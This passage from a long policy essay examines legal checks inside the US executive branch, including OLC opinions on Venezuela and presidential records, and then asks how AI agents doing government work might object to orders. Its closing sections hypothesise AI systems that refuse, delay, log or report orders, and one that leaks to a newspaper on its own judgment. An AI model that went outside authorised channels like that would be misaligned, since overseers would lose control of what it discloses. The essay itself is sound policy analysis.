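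But an approval rate can't show how many plans OLC stops. Suppose a White House has 100 proposals. Its staff drop 20 after OLC's lawyers warn them informally, and OLC then refuses 8 of the remaining 80. OLC has approved 72 of the 80 it ruled on, or 90%, but its review has stopped 28 proposals. If the staff had dropped none and OLC had refused 10 of the 100, the approval rate would still be 90%, but review would have stopped only 10.

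The approval rate can also hide weak review. If the White House sends OLC only its 50 safest proposals and OLC refuses 5, the rate is again 90%, even though the 50 riskiest proposals have gone ahead without review.

Kim's comparison between presidents and agencies has similar problems. White House lawyers may well screen out a president's weakest ideas before OLC writes anything. Agencies often go to OLC because two of them disagree, so one has to lose, and an impartial office might reject about half of the agencies' positions in such cases.

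Kim's results about courts are harder to explain this way. Judges overturned challenged presidential actions at a much higher rate than challenged agency actions. If early screening had already removed the presidents' weakest plans, the rest should have done at least as well in court as the agencies' plans. People may sue mostly over a president's most provocative acts, which would raise the president's failure rate. Even so, the court results support Ackerman more than any other part of Kim's study does.

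A later study, *Political Threads in Legal Tapestry*, looked at OLC's language instead of its answers. It used a computer to analyse executive branch legal opinions from 1934 to 2022 and found significant partisan differences in word choice. This casts some doubt on OLC's neutrality, although the differences did not track the wider growth of political polarisation. Presidents of different parties also ask about different things, which might explain some of the variation.

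### OLC's sidelining and return

Trump signed 26 executive orders on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Goldsmith suspects that the White House skipped the usual review by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). His suspicion is plausible because the order on birthright citizenship contradicted an earlier OLC opinion, but this isn't proof, since OLC could have changed its view in an unpublished document.

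If the White House did skip OLC's review, that review may not have been very thorough anyway. POGO's *Justice Department's Secret Law Still Prevalent, Documents Show* (2017) reports that in January 2017 OLC used a two-page memo to approve Trump's order restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The memo had the same date as the order, and judges began blocking the order within days.

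By late 2025 OLC was busy again under T. Elliot Gaiser, a former Ohio solicitor general. It approved the boat strikes in September and the seizure of Venezuela's president in December. Talking Points Memo reports that OLC also wrote at least one opinion on the war Trump later began against Iran. An October 2026 Washington Post article, excerpted by Political Wire, said that OLC had affirmed some of the administration's most controversial actions and that courts had later struck some of them down.

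Frequent consultation with the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) doesn't necessarily constrain a president. In 2015 Goldsmith wrote about the "decline of OLC" because Obama's White House was consulting it less. In 2019 a former OLC lawyer replied in Just Security's *The Real Decline of OLC* that the office had been deeply involved in decisions during the torture scandal, its worst period. If OLC always says yes, the White House has good reason to keep asking, but each approval means less because everyone expects it.

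The same lawyer thought this was already happening in Trump's first term. A statute says that the Treasury secretary "shall furnish" tax returns when the chairman of the House tax committee requests them in writing. OLC advised that the secretary had reasonably concluded that the chairman's real motive was political, and so could withhold Trump's returns. The lawyer couldn't see how anyone would reliably separate political motives from legislative ones, or why OLC should protect a president's personal finances.

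### The opinion on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, whom federal prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. Congress had not authorised the attack. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved it in an opinion dated 23 December, which the administration published soon afterwards with some passages blacked out.

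Since 1994 OLC has used a two-part test for whether a president may use force without asking Congress. The operation must serve the national interest, and its expected nature, scope and duration must fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". Neither the courts nor Congress has endorsed this test. The first part excludes very little, since the president largely decides what the national interest is.

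The second part should have been hard to satisfy, because the Venezuela plan included both a bombardment and ground troops. OLC had approved sending ground troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombardment would come first, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground invasion would follow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* accuses OLC of relying on both precedents for the powers they recognized while ignoring their limits.

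OLC admitted most of the difficulties. It said the plan involved the type of forces "most likely to require congressional approval", and that they might pass as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites on their way. It had no intelligence that Venezuela was about to attack the United States, and intelligence agencies had struggled to corroborate reports that Maduro personally directed the drug trade. OLC thought that even losing the whole strike force would probably not amount to a war in the constitutional sense, and compared this with the 40,934 US casualties in Vietnam. It concluded only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation was not a war.

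There is a reasonable case for the opinion. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, back to face drug charges, and OLC had written that year about enforcing American law abroad. Goldsmith thought OLC's precedents made it "fairly easy" to justify the Venezuela operation, though he wasn't praising them. A defender could add that OLC was candid about how thin the evidence was, as a good adviser to a president should be under the client's-lawyer model.

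This defence justifies OLC's role as an adviser better than its role as a check on the president. OLC set out the arguments and left the president to decide whether the operation was a war, although the test was supposed to limit his power. According to Just Security, OLC's lawyers could have used the same material to advise against the attack. A president could probably approve almost any operation of this size under the same reasoning.

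How the White House frames its request also affects what OLC can catch. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*, written before the opinion came out, points out that OLC answers only the question the White House asks, using the facts the White House supplies. Officials could ask whether troops may help arrest an indicted man and not mention any plan to control his country's oil. Trump was soon discussing such a plan in public.

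The same essay suggests that whether law shaped the policy is a fairer test of its influence than the quality of the final opinion. Abram Chayes, a State Department lawyer during the Cuban missile crisis, defended the quarantine of Cuba by calling law a "moulding factor" in the policy, even though the legal position was controversial. Applying this test to Venezuela requires knowing which lawyers the White House consulted, how early, and whether anything changed as a result. Very little of this is public. The opinion is dated eleven days before the attack and uses the operation's code name, Absolute Resolve, so planning was well advanced by the time OLC signed it.

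### The Presidential Records Act

The Venezuela opinion at least built on OLC's precedents. Three months later OLC abandoned one that had stood for almost half a century.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a presidency's official papers public property and requires the White House to preserve them. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon signed an agreement that would have let him destroy his records. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier law covering Nixon's papers in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). In 1978, OLC advised Congress that it could legislate to preserve presidents' papers more generally.

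On 1 April 2026 OLC told the White House counsel that the entire act was unconstitutional and that Trump "need not further comply" with it. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the president's powers, but OLC reasoned that a law burdening those powers can't qualify. It also argued that Congress's power to investigate the executive did not justify the act. It compared the act to a law seizing the papers of Supreme Court justices.

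Shaub found three main faults in the 52-page opinion. It never mentions the clause that lets Congress make rules about federal property, although the Justice Department had relied mainly on that clause in the Nixon case. It treats a duty to keep papers as a duty to hand them over, even though the act lets presidents restrict access for twelve years and claim executive privilege after that. And it dismisses the Supreme Court's decision in the Nixon case as "wrong". He could not think of another OLC opinion that treated a directly relevant Supreme Court precedent so casually.

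Defenders of the opinion mainly point out that presidents decided what to do with their own papers for about 200 years, until the disputes with Nixon. Michael Edney, a lawyer who worked in the Bush administration, called the act an "overbroad statutory incursion" into the executive's prerogatives, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The administration also argues that advisers will be less honest with a president if the government has to keep everything they write.

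History supports the view that presidents owned their papers. Congress bought James Madison's papers from his widow, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought they were already public property. But this doesn't show that Congress can't change the rule. Edney himself thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records, which is hard to reconcile with OLC's view that no part of the act can survive. John Bellinger, another lawyer from Bush's White House, told KJZZ that such papers are often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader said to each other.

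The day after OLC issued the opinion, the White House counsel's office told staff that keeping records was now voluntary and that they should not preserve most text messages, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of several groups that sued. The Justice Department replied that the new policy still met the act's preservation requirements. Shaub noticed that the policy applied only to "staff" and "employees", words that probably don't include the president.

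On 20 May Judge John Bates ruled that the Presidential Records Act was probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to comply with it, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). The plaintiffs could sue partly because they regularly request presidential records. Bates found a "substantial risk" that officials were failing to preserve those records or soon would be, Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* reports. His order took effect on 26 May. It covers Trump's chief of staff and the National Security Council, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance, CBS News reports.

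The administration appealed, arguing only that the whole act is unconstitutional. At a hearing on 16 October, the appeals judges pressed its lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end. Foretek (2026) writes in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* that they "hounded" the lawyer. News outlets had not reported a ruling by early December.

These events count against Morrison's view. OLC had helped to keep presidents within the act for decades, and then it removed the constraint itself, apparently without any pressing need. Shaub thinks the White House wanted the answer it got. In August OLC answered another broad question from the White House, about executive privilege for private advisers. It noted in *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) that it would need more facts to say whether any particular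 conversation was covered. OLC's guidance discourages abstract questions, though the former OLC lawyer in Just Security says the office can't refuse a formal request from the White House counsel.

Ackerman's prediction has held up better. The years 2025 and 2026 are not a fair sample, because the public sees OLC's approvals but not any plans its lawyers may have talked officials out of. Still, lawyers have less chance to dissuade officials if the White House skips them or asks for sweeping permission. Posner and Vermeule can reasonably say that weak legal arguments did Trump little political harm. But Bates's order fits poorly with their theory, because it imposed a legal duty on White House staff that didn't depend on voters objecting first.

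### When presidents have given way

Review has worked best when a plan could not easily continue without someone's signature. Comey could object to Bush's surveillance programme by not signing its next renewal, although Bush went ahead without his signature for a few days. In early 2025, Trump's orders that lacked OLC approval apparently went ahead too, because the officials who carried them out didn't insist on seeing it.

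The threat to resign put pressure on the president that the missing signature alone had not, but such a threat works only when it comes from people the president needs to keep. In February 2025 several federal prosecutors resigned rather than ask a court to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, and the Justice Department found other lawyers to sign the request. Such resignations can even help an administration that wants more compliant lawyers.

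Officials also take legal advice more seriously if they fear prosecution later, but an OLC opinion that approves their plan largely removes that fear. Fear of prosecution restrains the president much less, because he has broad immunity for his official acts and can pardon the people who help him.

An outside audience can make an objection harder to ignore. Alberto Mora's threat to sign his memo worked partly because a signed memo might reach a court or a newspaper. Secrecy weakens this pressure. CBS News reports that the Justice Department is withholding its entire legal analysis of whether Trump could accept a luxury jet from Qatar, and that it had earlier told the group requesting the analysis that processing would take 620 days. But publicity isn't enough. The administration published the Venezuela opinion, which drew strong criticism, and later fought Iran without at first publishing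 any legal justification.

For an internal legal objection to constrain a president, its audience needs some power of its own. Gillian Metzger argued in 2009 that checks inside and outside the executive branch depend on each other. Congress creates and funds many of the internal offices, and courts give agencies a reason to listen to their lawyers and experts. Those offices in turn produce the reports and objections that Congress and the courts use. The whistleblower's complaint about Ukraine had force because a House committee could demand it, and OLC's opinion on presidential records lost much of its force because a judge could reject it.

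If Metzger is right, an attack on congressional oversight also weakens the executive's own lawyers. After Democrats won control of congressional committees in November 2026, the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House oversight committee, that his planned investigations might become criminal. Trump signed an order telling federal contractors to clear their dealings with Congress through the White House. In *Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime*, Vladeck says he thinks the legal threats are mostly posturing. The threats could still discourage a contractor from telling Congress that an agency had ignored its lawyers.

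Finally, legal review constrains a president only if he asks for it before committing himself and is willing to hear no. A lawyer who learns of a plan early can suggest changes the president can easily accept, instead of having to tell him to abandon it when the aircraft are ready. According to Goldsmith, Obama's White House counsel warned him of a "looming" legal problem over Libya around 10 May 2011, about ten days before the sixty-day limit. But the bombing had been under way since March, and OLC's view would have required him to stop it.

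## Does the democratic objection to judicial review apply to internal checks?

When a government lawyer talks a president out of a plan, an unelected official has changed what an elected one does. Defenders of internal review can still argue that the counter-majoritarian objection doesn't apply to it:

1. The objection is to unelected people having the last word.
2. Lawyers inside the executive branch don't have the last word, because the president can override them.
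3. They use authority that belongs to the president, who can take it back.
4. So the elected leader remains in charge even when they object.

This describes OLC's formal position well, but it fits some other internal checks badly. Even OLC's lawyers can have more power over a president than the formal rules suggest.

### Is the objection about the last word?

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) makes the general case against letting judges strike down statutes. He imagines a society that has a working elected legislature, decent courts and a commitment to rights, but whose citizens disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Judges disagree too, and settle the matter by voting. Waldron sees no reason to expect their votes to protect rights better than the legislature's. He also thinks that letting a few unelected judges prevail denies citizens an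 equal say.

He opposes judicial review "as a mode of final decisionmaking" and does not attack weaker arrangements. British courts, for example, can declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force unless the government and Parliament change it. For the president, an OLC opinion is similarly only advice.

Waldron also excludes judicial review of executive action from his objection, though Bickel's objection covered it. Waldron says almost everyone accepts that an elected executive must stay within the law and that courts may hold officials to it. If he is right, a judge needs no special democratic justification to stop a president from violating a statute, and a subordinate who only warns the president has even less need of one.

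Waldron admits in a footnote that there is more to say about statutes that are very old or need a lot of interpretation. This is a large gap, since presidents and their lawyers often fight about such statutes. The War Powers Resolution was 38 years old when Obama's lawyers argued about whether bombing Libya counted as "hostilities". The winners of that argument were arguably making the rule as much as applying it.

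### Can a president really override his lawyers?

Canada's legislatures can pass a law that applies "notwithstanding" many of the rights in the Charter, so the courts do not formally have the last word on those rights. Legislatures rarely use this power, and Waldron thinks it makes Canadian judicial review only slightly less objectionable. The legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy disagrees, arguing that voters and their representatives are free to leave the power unused. Waldron answers that a legislature that uses it appears to be setting rights aside, when it usually just disagrees with the judges about what the rights mean.

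A president who overrides OLC will also look as if he is breaking the law, even if he sincerely thinks OLC misread it, which probably helps explain why presidents so rarely do it. But he can get around an objection more easily than a Canadian legislature can, by asking another lawyer, as Obama did over Libya, or by replacing the head of OLC. And if he gives way because he expects voters to be angry, the voters are still influencing the decision. So the rarity of overrides doesn't show that lawyers have taken over the president's power.

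But a president can only override an objection he hears about. During Trump's first term, Congress refused to give him billions of dollars for a border wall. Russell Vought and Mark Paoletta, then officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which controls how agencies spend their money, worked out that Trump could declare a national emergency and take the money from elsewhere in the government. According to Paoletta's account, reported by ProPublica, White House chief of staff John Kelly kept the plan from Trump because "God knows what he'll do". (Kelly did not respond to ProPublica.) Trump learned of the plan when he pressed OMB's director to find the money, and he replaced Kelly within days.

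If Paoletta's account is right, Kelly had a veto over the plan for as long as Trump didn't know about it. Kelly was not a lawyer, and he doesn't seem to have thought the plan was illegal. But a lawyer could block a lawful option in the same way, by never mentioning it.

On 18 December 2020, after Trump had lost the election, allies including Sidney Powell and Michael Flynn proposed at an Oval Office meeting that he order the military to seize voting machines in states he had lost (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, and other White House lawyers rejected the idea in front of Trump, and he never gave the order. He had heard both sides and could still have gone ahead, so the lawyers had advised him rather than overruled him. Their advice also helped to protect the result of an election, so it would be strange to call it undemocratic.

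Officials can also go beyond advice by delaying a plan, leaking it or resigning. Delay does little harm to a president with three years left and no deadline, but a lawyer who holds up a plan for six weeks in the last month of a term has blocked it. A leak lets the public judge the plan, but the leaker chooses what the public sees. The threat of a leak may also make a president drop a lawful plan that voters would have liked.

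Resignation is easier to defend. Nobody has to keep working for a president, and a president whose officials resign can still act and replace them. Bush could have let Comey and Mueller go in 2004, but their departure might have exposed a secret programme, so their threat to resign probably also worked a little like a threat to leak.

### Whose authority do the objectors use?

OLC fits this premise well, because its authority comes from the president and he can dismiss its head.

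The democratic objection is harder to dismiss for career lawyers. Someone who joined the Justice Department under Bill Clinton could have reviewed the plans of every president since, including some whom voters chose specifically to undo their predecessors' work. A president may also not know which lawyer is slowing him down, in which case even an unlimited power to fire people is of little use. But job protection lets career lawyers keep their jobs after saying no without giving them the power to decide, since a superior can still reject their advice or give the file to someone else.

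The argument doesn't apply to inspectors general and judge advocates, at least where Congress has given them duties of their own. The president didn't give inspectors general their duty to report to Congress and can't take it away, although he can dismiss the person who performs it. These officials need a different democratic defence, which is that an elected Congress created their duties by law.

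### Which majority does a lawyer defend?

Members of Congress, like the president, are elected and have a stake in these disputes. Lawyers inside the executive branch often object to a plan because a statute forbids it. If they are right about the statute, they are defending a decision that a majority in each house made.

A lawyer's approval can then be harder to reconcile with majority rule than a refusal. In July 2019 Trump asked OMB to freeze security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Vought held back $214 million, and Paoletta, as OMB's general counsel, signed off on a memo authorising the freeze. The Government Accountability Office later found the freeze illegal, ProPublica reports. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 had banned presidents from withholding money this way, with narrow exceptions that need Congress's approval. Paoletta, an unelected lawyer, had therefore helped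 the president to thwart Congress.

Paoletta has since argued that the 1974 act is unconstitutional. In his view, a spending law sets a maximum, and the president may spend far less. He also argues that somebody has to reconcile statutes because Congress passes them at different times and for conflicting purposes. That is a fair point about statutes that do conflict, but it is hard to see what conflict required the president to withhold aid from Ukraine while he was asking for an investigation of Joe Biden. ProPublica says most legal experts consider Paoletta's theory fringe. William Rehnquist, a conservative who later became chief justice, wrote in 1969 that "neither reason nor precedent" supported a presidential power to withhold funds. Talking Points Memo's *‘He Just Lied to America’* reports that Vought again denied breaking the law around the time of a Senate hearing in April 2026.

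Congress can't easily correct an approval like this. It has already passed the law that the president's lawyers have explained away. If it passed a clearer one, the president could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Even then, OLC could advise that the new law was unconstitutional. When OLC rejected the Presidential Records Act, a few unelected lawyers set aside a statute, which is what Bickel complained that judges do. But the president could have rejected their advice, unlike a court's ruling, and has to answer for accepting it.

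A president who overrides his lawyers answers to voters for it only if they find out. Bush overrode the Justice Department in March 2004 and won re-election that November, but the public did not learn about the warrantless wiretapping until December 2005. The elected leader stayed in charge throughout, as the argument for internal review requires. Yet voters could not take his decision into account in 2004, and he never ran for office again.

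Some refusals go against Congress. A lawyer may misread a statute and block something Congress allowed, or may object on constitutional grounds to something Congress explicitly approved. In those cases the lawyer can't claim to be enforcing a majority's decision, so the complaint about unelected officials is much stronger.

### The complaint that lawyers thwarted a president

Vought now runs OMB, and Paoletta is its general counsel again. They think lawyers had far too much power over Trump in his first term. Their argument begins with elections. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy book that conservative groups prepared for the next Republican president, starts from unitary executive theory and the president's accountability to voters. In his chapter, *Executive Office of the President of the United States*, Vought says a new president instead finds a bureaucracy pursuing "its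 own policy plans and preferences". He objects in particular to agencies that rule out an option on the "mere assertion (and not proof)" that the law forbids it.

An official who calls a plan unwise has to argue with everyone who disagrees, but a government lawyer who calls it illegal may end the discussion, because few other people in the room can judge the claim and nobody wants a record of having ignored it. If the lawyer is wrong, the president loses a policy that people voted for, usually with no consequences for the lawyer. Voters can't remove the lawyer and may never learn why the policy was dropped.

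Some government lawyers protect their agencies as well as the law. A former OMB official told ProPublica that when Vought was planning to merge or abolish agencies in Trump's first term, the agencies' general counsels called the White House counsel and said, "We're not trying to introduce legislation to delete ourselves, are we?" The law allows a president to ask Congress to abolish an agency.

Paoletta thinks staff may argue only until the president decides. In November 2024, while working on Trump's transition, he wrote that career Justice Department employees must then carry out the plan or leave, according to RNA News' *Trump transition figure warns DOJ lawyers*, a repost of a Politico report. The Hill's *Trump transition lawyer* reports that another Trump ally said employees who disagreed with the president's policies could resign and run for Congress. This is the simplest form of the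 democratic objection, which holds that people should have to persuade voters before they get the power to stop a president's policy.

But the complaint is weak on who did the thwarting. Goldsmith points out in Executive Functions that Vought and Paoletta meant lawyers whom Trump himself had appointed to the White House and the Justice Department, not career attorneys. He could have overruled or dismissed any of them, and voters could reasonably hold him responsible for choosing them. The ally quoted in The Hill also said that employees must carry out the president's "lawful orders", and these lawyers were trying to work out which orders were lawful.

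Vought's remedy also goes much further than his complaint requires. If the problem is assertion without proof, a president can make lawyers write down their reasons and have someone test them. In a 2023 speech obtained by ProPublica, Vought told supporters that he wanted to build a "shadow" Office of Legal Counsel before Trump returned to power. The next year he said he didn't want Trump to lose time to "fights in the Oval Office about whether something is legal or doable or moral". *Radical Constitutional Change* notes that he had also urged conservatives to "throw off the precedents and legal paradigms" of the past two centuries, so it is unclear what proof he would have accepted from a lawyer.

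Trump is free to choose lawyers who share Vought's views, and he evidently wanted to. But advisers who ensure that a president never hears a serious legal objection are also making a decision for him. Kelly did something similar when he allegedly kept the wall plan from Trump.

### Katyal's internal separation of powers

Neal Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown, thought lawyers inside the executive had too little power over presidents. He had just represented a Guantanamo prisoner in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court rejected Bush's military commissions. OLC had advised that the commissions were legal. In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006), he called the office's judgement over the previous five years "atrocious".

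Katyal's argument starts from Congress. The framers expected major changes to need legislation, but after the September 11 attacks Congress mostly passed vague laws or none, and the president made the important decisions himself. Katyal therefore wanted to create some of the missing rivalry within the executive branch:

- Agencies would have overlapping responsibilities, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, would have to persuade each other.
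- Civil servants would get better careers and stronger protection. His model was the Foreign Service, whose "Dissent Channel" lets any employee send an objection to the State Department's leaders.
- OLC would keep advising the president but would stop resolving legal disputes between agencies. Katyal thought nobody wants an adviser who has ruled against him, so OLC was too tempted to say yes.
- A new Director of Adjudication would resolve those disputes, and the president could override the director's decisions.
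- Agencies would report more to Congress, where the minority party could hold hearings of its own.

He also wanted courts to stop deferring to a president's reading of international law unless it had come through a process like this.

The presidential override is Katyal's main answer to the democratic objection. In *Internal separation of powers*, he says he wants to keep the unitary executive, which he thinks is valuable in a crisis. But he argues that a president's right to control the executive branch doesn't determine how the president's advice should be organised. This is a strong reply to Vought, because a president who has to hear from the State Department before rejecting its view is delayed but loses no power.

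Katyal also doubts that elections are enough of a check on decisions about terrorism, the area he studied. The government makes many of these decisions in secret, and they often affect people who can't vote, such as foreign prisoners. Even a perfectly informed electorate might not care much about those people.

The president's power to override is also the weak point of Katyal's plan. He concedes that officials may stop objecting if they expect the president to overrule or fire them. He hopes that reports to Congress will discourage overrides enough to prevent this. But he proposed internal checks because Congress had stopped doing its job, so he can't rely heavily on Congress to read the reports. Hearings called by the minority party would help a little, although a minority can't pass legislation. His overlapping agencies would also create more opportunities for delay and make it harder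 for voters to work out whom to blame.

### From notice to a final block

How strongly the democratic objection applies to an internal check depends mostly on what the president must do to overcome it. The table starts with the weakest check.

| Check | Who answers to voters for the result | Cost if the objector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a plan may be illegal | The president, through the official who goes ahead | Almost none |
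| Reasoned advice against the plan | The president, if the advice reaches him or someone he controls | Some staff time; a lawful plan may die if officials treat the advice as an order |
| A written reply before proceeding | The president, with a record of who decided and why | A short delay, and a document that opponents may use |
| Delay until a named superior overrides | The superior who signs, and the president who can dismiss him or her | Lost time, which can be serious in an emergency or near a deadline |
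| Refusal to take part | The president, as long as someone else can do the work | The cost of a replacement, or the whole plan if there isn't one |
| Final block | Nobody in the executive branch | The whole plan, unless a court or Congress revives it |

Suppose a president wants the Education Department to cancel a grant programme by Friday, and a department lawyer wrongly believes that a statute forbids it. If the lawyer can only give notice or advice, the secretary can cancel the programme on time. If the secretary must reply in writing, someone spends Thursday writing a two-page explanation of why the statute allows the cancellation. If the programme must continue until the secretary personally overrides the lawyer, and the secretary is travelling, it may run until Monday. If the lawyer refuses to sign the papers, a colleague can sign them. The lawyer's mistake would defeat the president's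 policy only if the lawyer could block the cancellation and nobody could override the block.

The written reply is probably the best compromise. It addresses Vought's complaint, because the lawyer has to give reasons that someone can answer. It also makes the elected side explain itself, and if the exchange eventually becomes public, voters can judge both sides. If the president keeps the exchange secret indefinitely, the written reply loses much of this advantage.

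Delaying an order until a superior overrides the objection is acceptable if the superior is available and can act quickly. An OLC opinion works roughly like this for an agency. But if nobody with the power to override can be reached before a deadline, or if the objector can keep restarting the review, the delay effectively blocks the order.

Tuccille (2025) suggests a useful test for refusal in *Some Democrats Urge the Military To 'Refuse Illegal Orders.'* Six Democratic members of Congress had made a video telling members of the military and the intelligence agencies that they could refuse illegal orders. Tuccille, a libertarian who would like to see more refusals, asked how the six members would feel if tax, firearms and environmental officials refused orders on the same grounds under a Democratic president. Many of those officials could find a constitutional argument against some part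 of their work.

A narrow right to refuse passes this test fairly easily. Nearly everyone can accept that a soldier should refuse to shoot prisoners, whoever is president. One official's refusal to help with a less clearly unlawful order is also tolerable if someone else can take over. But if a whole agency refuses on an arguable point of law, the president cannot in practice carry out his policy, and the democratic objection applies almost as strongly as it does to a court.

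The harm done by wrongly approving an action matters too. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replied to Waldron that both legislatures and courts should have a veto over laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. He did not claim that judges understand rights better. His argument makes sense if violating someone's rights is worse than losing a useful law, because a second veto will prevent some violations but also block some useful laws. It could also justify stronger internal checks on interrogation than on grants. If an OLC lawyer had wrongly refused to approve waterboarding, the CIA would have lost an interrogation technique, whereas wrongly approving it helped interrogators to torture people.

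But Fallon defends a veto despite the democratic objection. His argument doesn't show that an internal veto avoids the objection, and a body with such a veto would owe the public the same justification that a court does. Ackerman's proposed tribunal would be such a body if the president could not overrule it. Its members would work inside the executive branch, but their final authority would make them very hard to distinguish from the judges Bickel had in mind.

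## What forms could an AI system's objection to officials take?

An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, leak it or resign, whether or not anyone planned for that. An AI system doing the same work will object only by accident or because somebody built it to. If agencies hand much of their work to AI, somebody will have to decide which orders the systems should question and what the systems should do when they receive one.

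### Obedient machines and the president

Presidents have long struggled to control the bureaucracy, even when the law was on their side. In 1952, Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, retells this story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He argues that AI could give presidents the complete control over the executive branch that they should have under unitary executive theory.

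Rozenshtein describes a "cognitive proxy" for the president, a model that an agency trains on his speeches, executive orders and social media posts until it predicts his preferences well. Officials then send every memo through the model, which flags whatever he would dislike. They can also use it to supply an opinion where the president has none. He can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely, but the model could check a rule on organic food labels against his agricultural priorities. His staff would occasionally ask him whether a few of the model's decisions were right.

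In his nearest real example, the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. That is a much more modest task than running a department, although AI systems have become far more capable since then.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter consider what the government would lose if AI agents replaced its human staff. People who carry out orders have their own consciences, and they may fear prosecution under a later president. Some of them talk to reporters, which is how the public learned about My Lai and Abu Ghraib. By default, AI agents would have neither a conscience nor a fear of prosecution, and their makers would design them to keep government secrets. They could also act too fast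 for a court to intervene.

Human officials' refusals are a limited check. When prosecutors resigned over the Eric Adams case, the Justice Department used other lawyers. But it had to find them, and the public could see from the resignations that something was wrong. An administration with obedient AI agents would not need to look for replacements.

The agenda is mostly questions, several of them about the executive's internal checks. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), or the effect of its opinions, needs reform so that a biased opinion can't enable harmful uses of AI. They ask whether inspectors general have the powers and expertise to oversee AI systems, and whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an untraceable way to reach them. They also ask how a watchdog can see enough of the executive branch while staying independent of the president. The Supreme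 Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* about eight weeks later probably made that last problem harder.

There is also a good case for obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a compliant AI workforce might improve "efficiency and democratic responsiveness", and they disagree with each other about how large a role AI should have in government. Suppose voters elect a president who promised to process disability claims faster, and managers who dislike his plan let it stall. Those managers have defeated the voters' choice, and unlike a judge, they don't have to publish their reasons. An AI system that carried out the plan promptly would make the government more responsive to voters.

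Rozenshtein thinks this argument leads to an absurd conclusion when taken to its limit. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. If that is what makes presidential control legitimate, a system that applies the president's preferences to every decision looks like "the apogee of democratic accountability". Rozenshtein thinks bureaucratic friction, including dissent by experts, may be what protects the country from tyranny.

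But only some friction protects the law. An official who stalls a lawful policy because he dislikes it and an official who refuses to falsify a record both slow the president down, and a designer could try to remove the first kind of resistance while keeping the second. Rozenshtein's argument is stronger against the cognitive proxy itself. When a model predicts what the president would think about a wetlands permit, the president hasn't decided anything, and voters can hardly judge him on a choice he never knew about.

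### From a warning to a report

The mildest objection an AI system can make is to warn the person using it. For example, a contracting officer might ask an AI assistant to draft a contract for a particular firm without inviting other bids. The assistant would write the draft and add that the price is above the level at which the rules normally require competition. The officer may know of an exception, or may just ignore the note. Warnings take very little effort, but people who see one on every document will stop reading them.

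An assistant can also decline a task. Suppose an official asks for a backdated memo that makes it look as if the agency considered public comments before issuing a rule, and the assistant won't write it. The official can still write the memo alone, so the refusal doesn't prevent much. A refusal would prevent far more if the task needed thousands of hours of work and the agency no longer had the staff to do it. The same model may also work in every other office, where it would presumably refuse too.

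An AI system can delay an order by asking a superior to confirm it. Suppose a budget analyst tells an AI assistant to hold back money that Congress appropriated for a housing programme until the fiscal year ends and the money expires. The assistant first asks the agency's chief financial officer to approve the instruction. Someone has to decide in advance whether payments continue while the assistant waits for an answer. If they do, the programme keeps receiving the money as Congress intended, however slow the reply. If they stop, a slow reply helps the analyst by bringing the money closer to expiring.

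Some work leaves no time for this. Rozenshtein imagines a US military system that detects a foreign cyber intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts the attacker's networks within three minutes, before any officer knows about it. If the system had to wait for a general to respond, it would lose the speed it was bought for.

The assistant can also obey and record its objection. Suppose a supervisor tells it to close 4,000 civil rights complaints without reading them. It warns her that the agency's regulations require a review, but closes them when she insists. It then saves the instruction, its warning and her reply in a log that she can't edit. The log doesn't immediately help the people whose complaints were closed, but an inspector general or a judge may read it later, and the supervisor knows that. The log is much less useful if the head of her agency can delete it.

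An AI system could report an objection to someone outside the office. For example, if a hospital manager asked an assistant to change the dates on a waiting list, it could alert the department's inspector general through a channel the department had set up for such reports. This would differ from a leak because the department had authorised it. An assistant that emailed a newspaper would be choosing for itself which government information to disclose, and it might have misunderstood the request, since the manager could have been correcting real mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI systems that automatically report misconduct to Congress "in appropriate cases", but they do not specify which cases those would be.

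### The proposal for law-following AI

Designers still need a rule for when a system should object. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. A law-following AI carries out instructions but refuses to take illegal actions, even when ordered to. The article is mainly about future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

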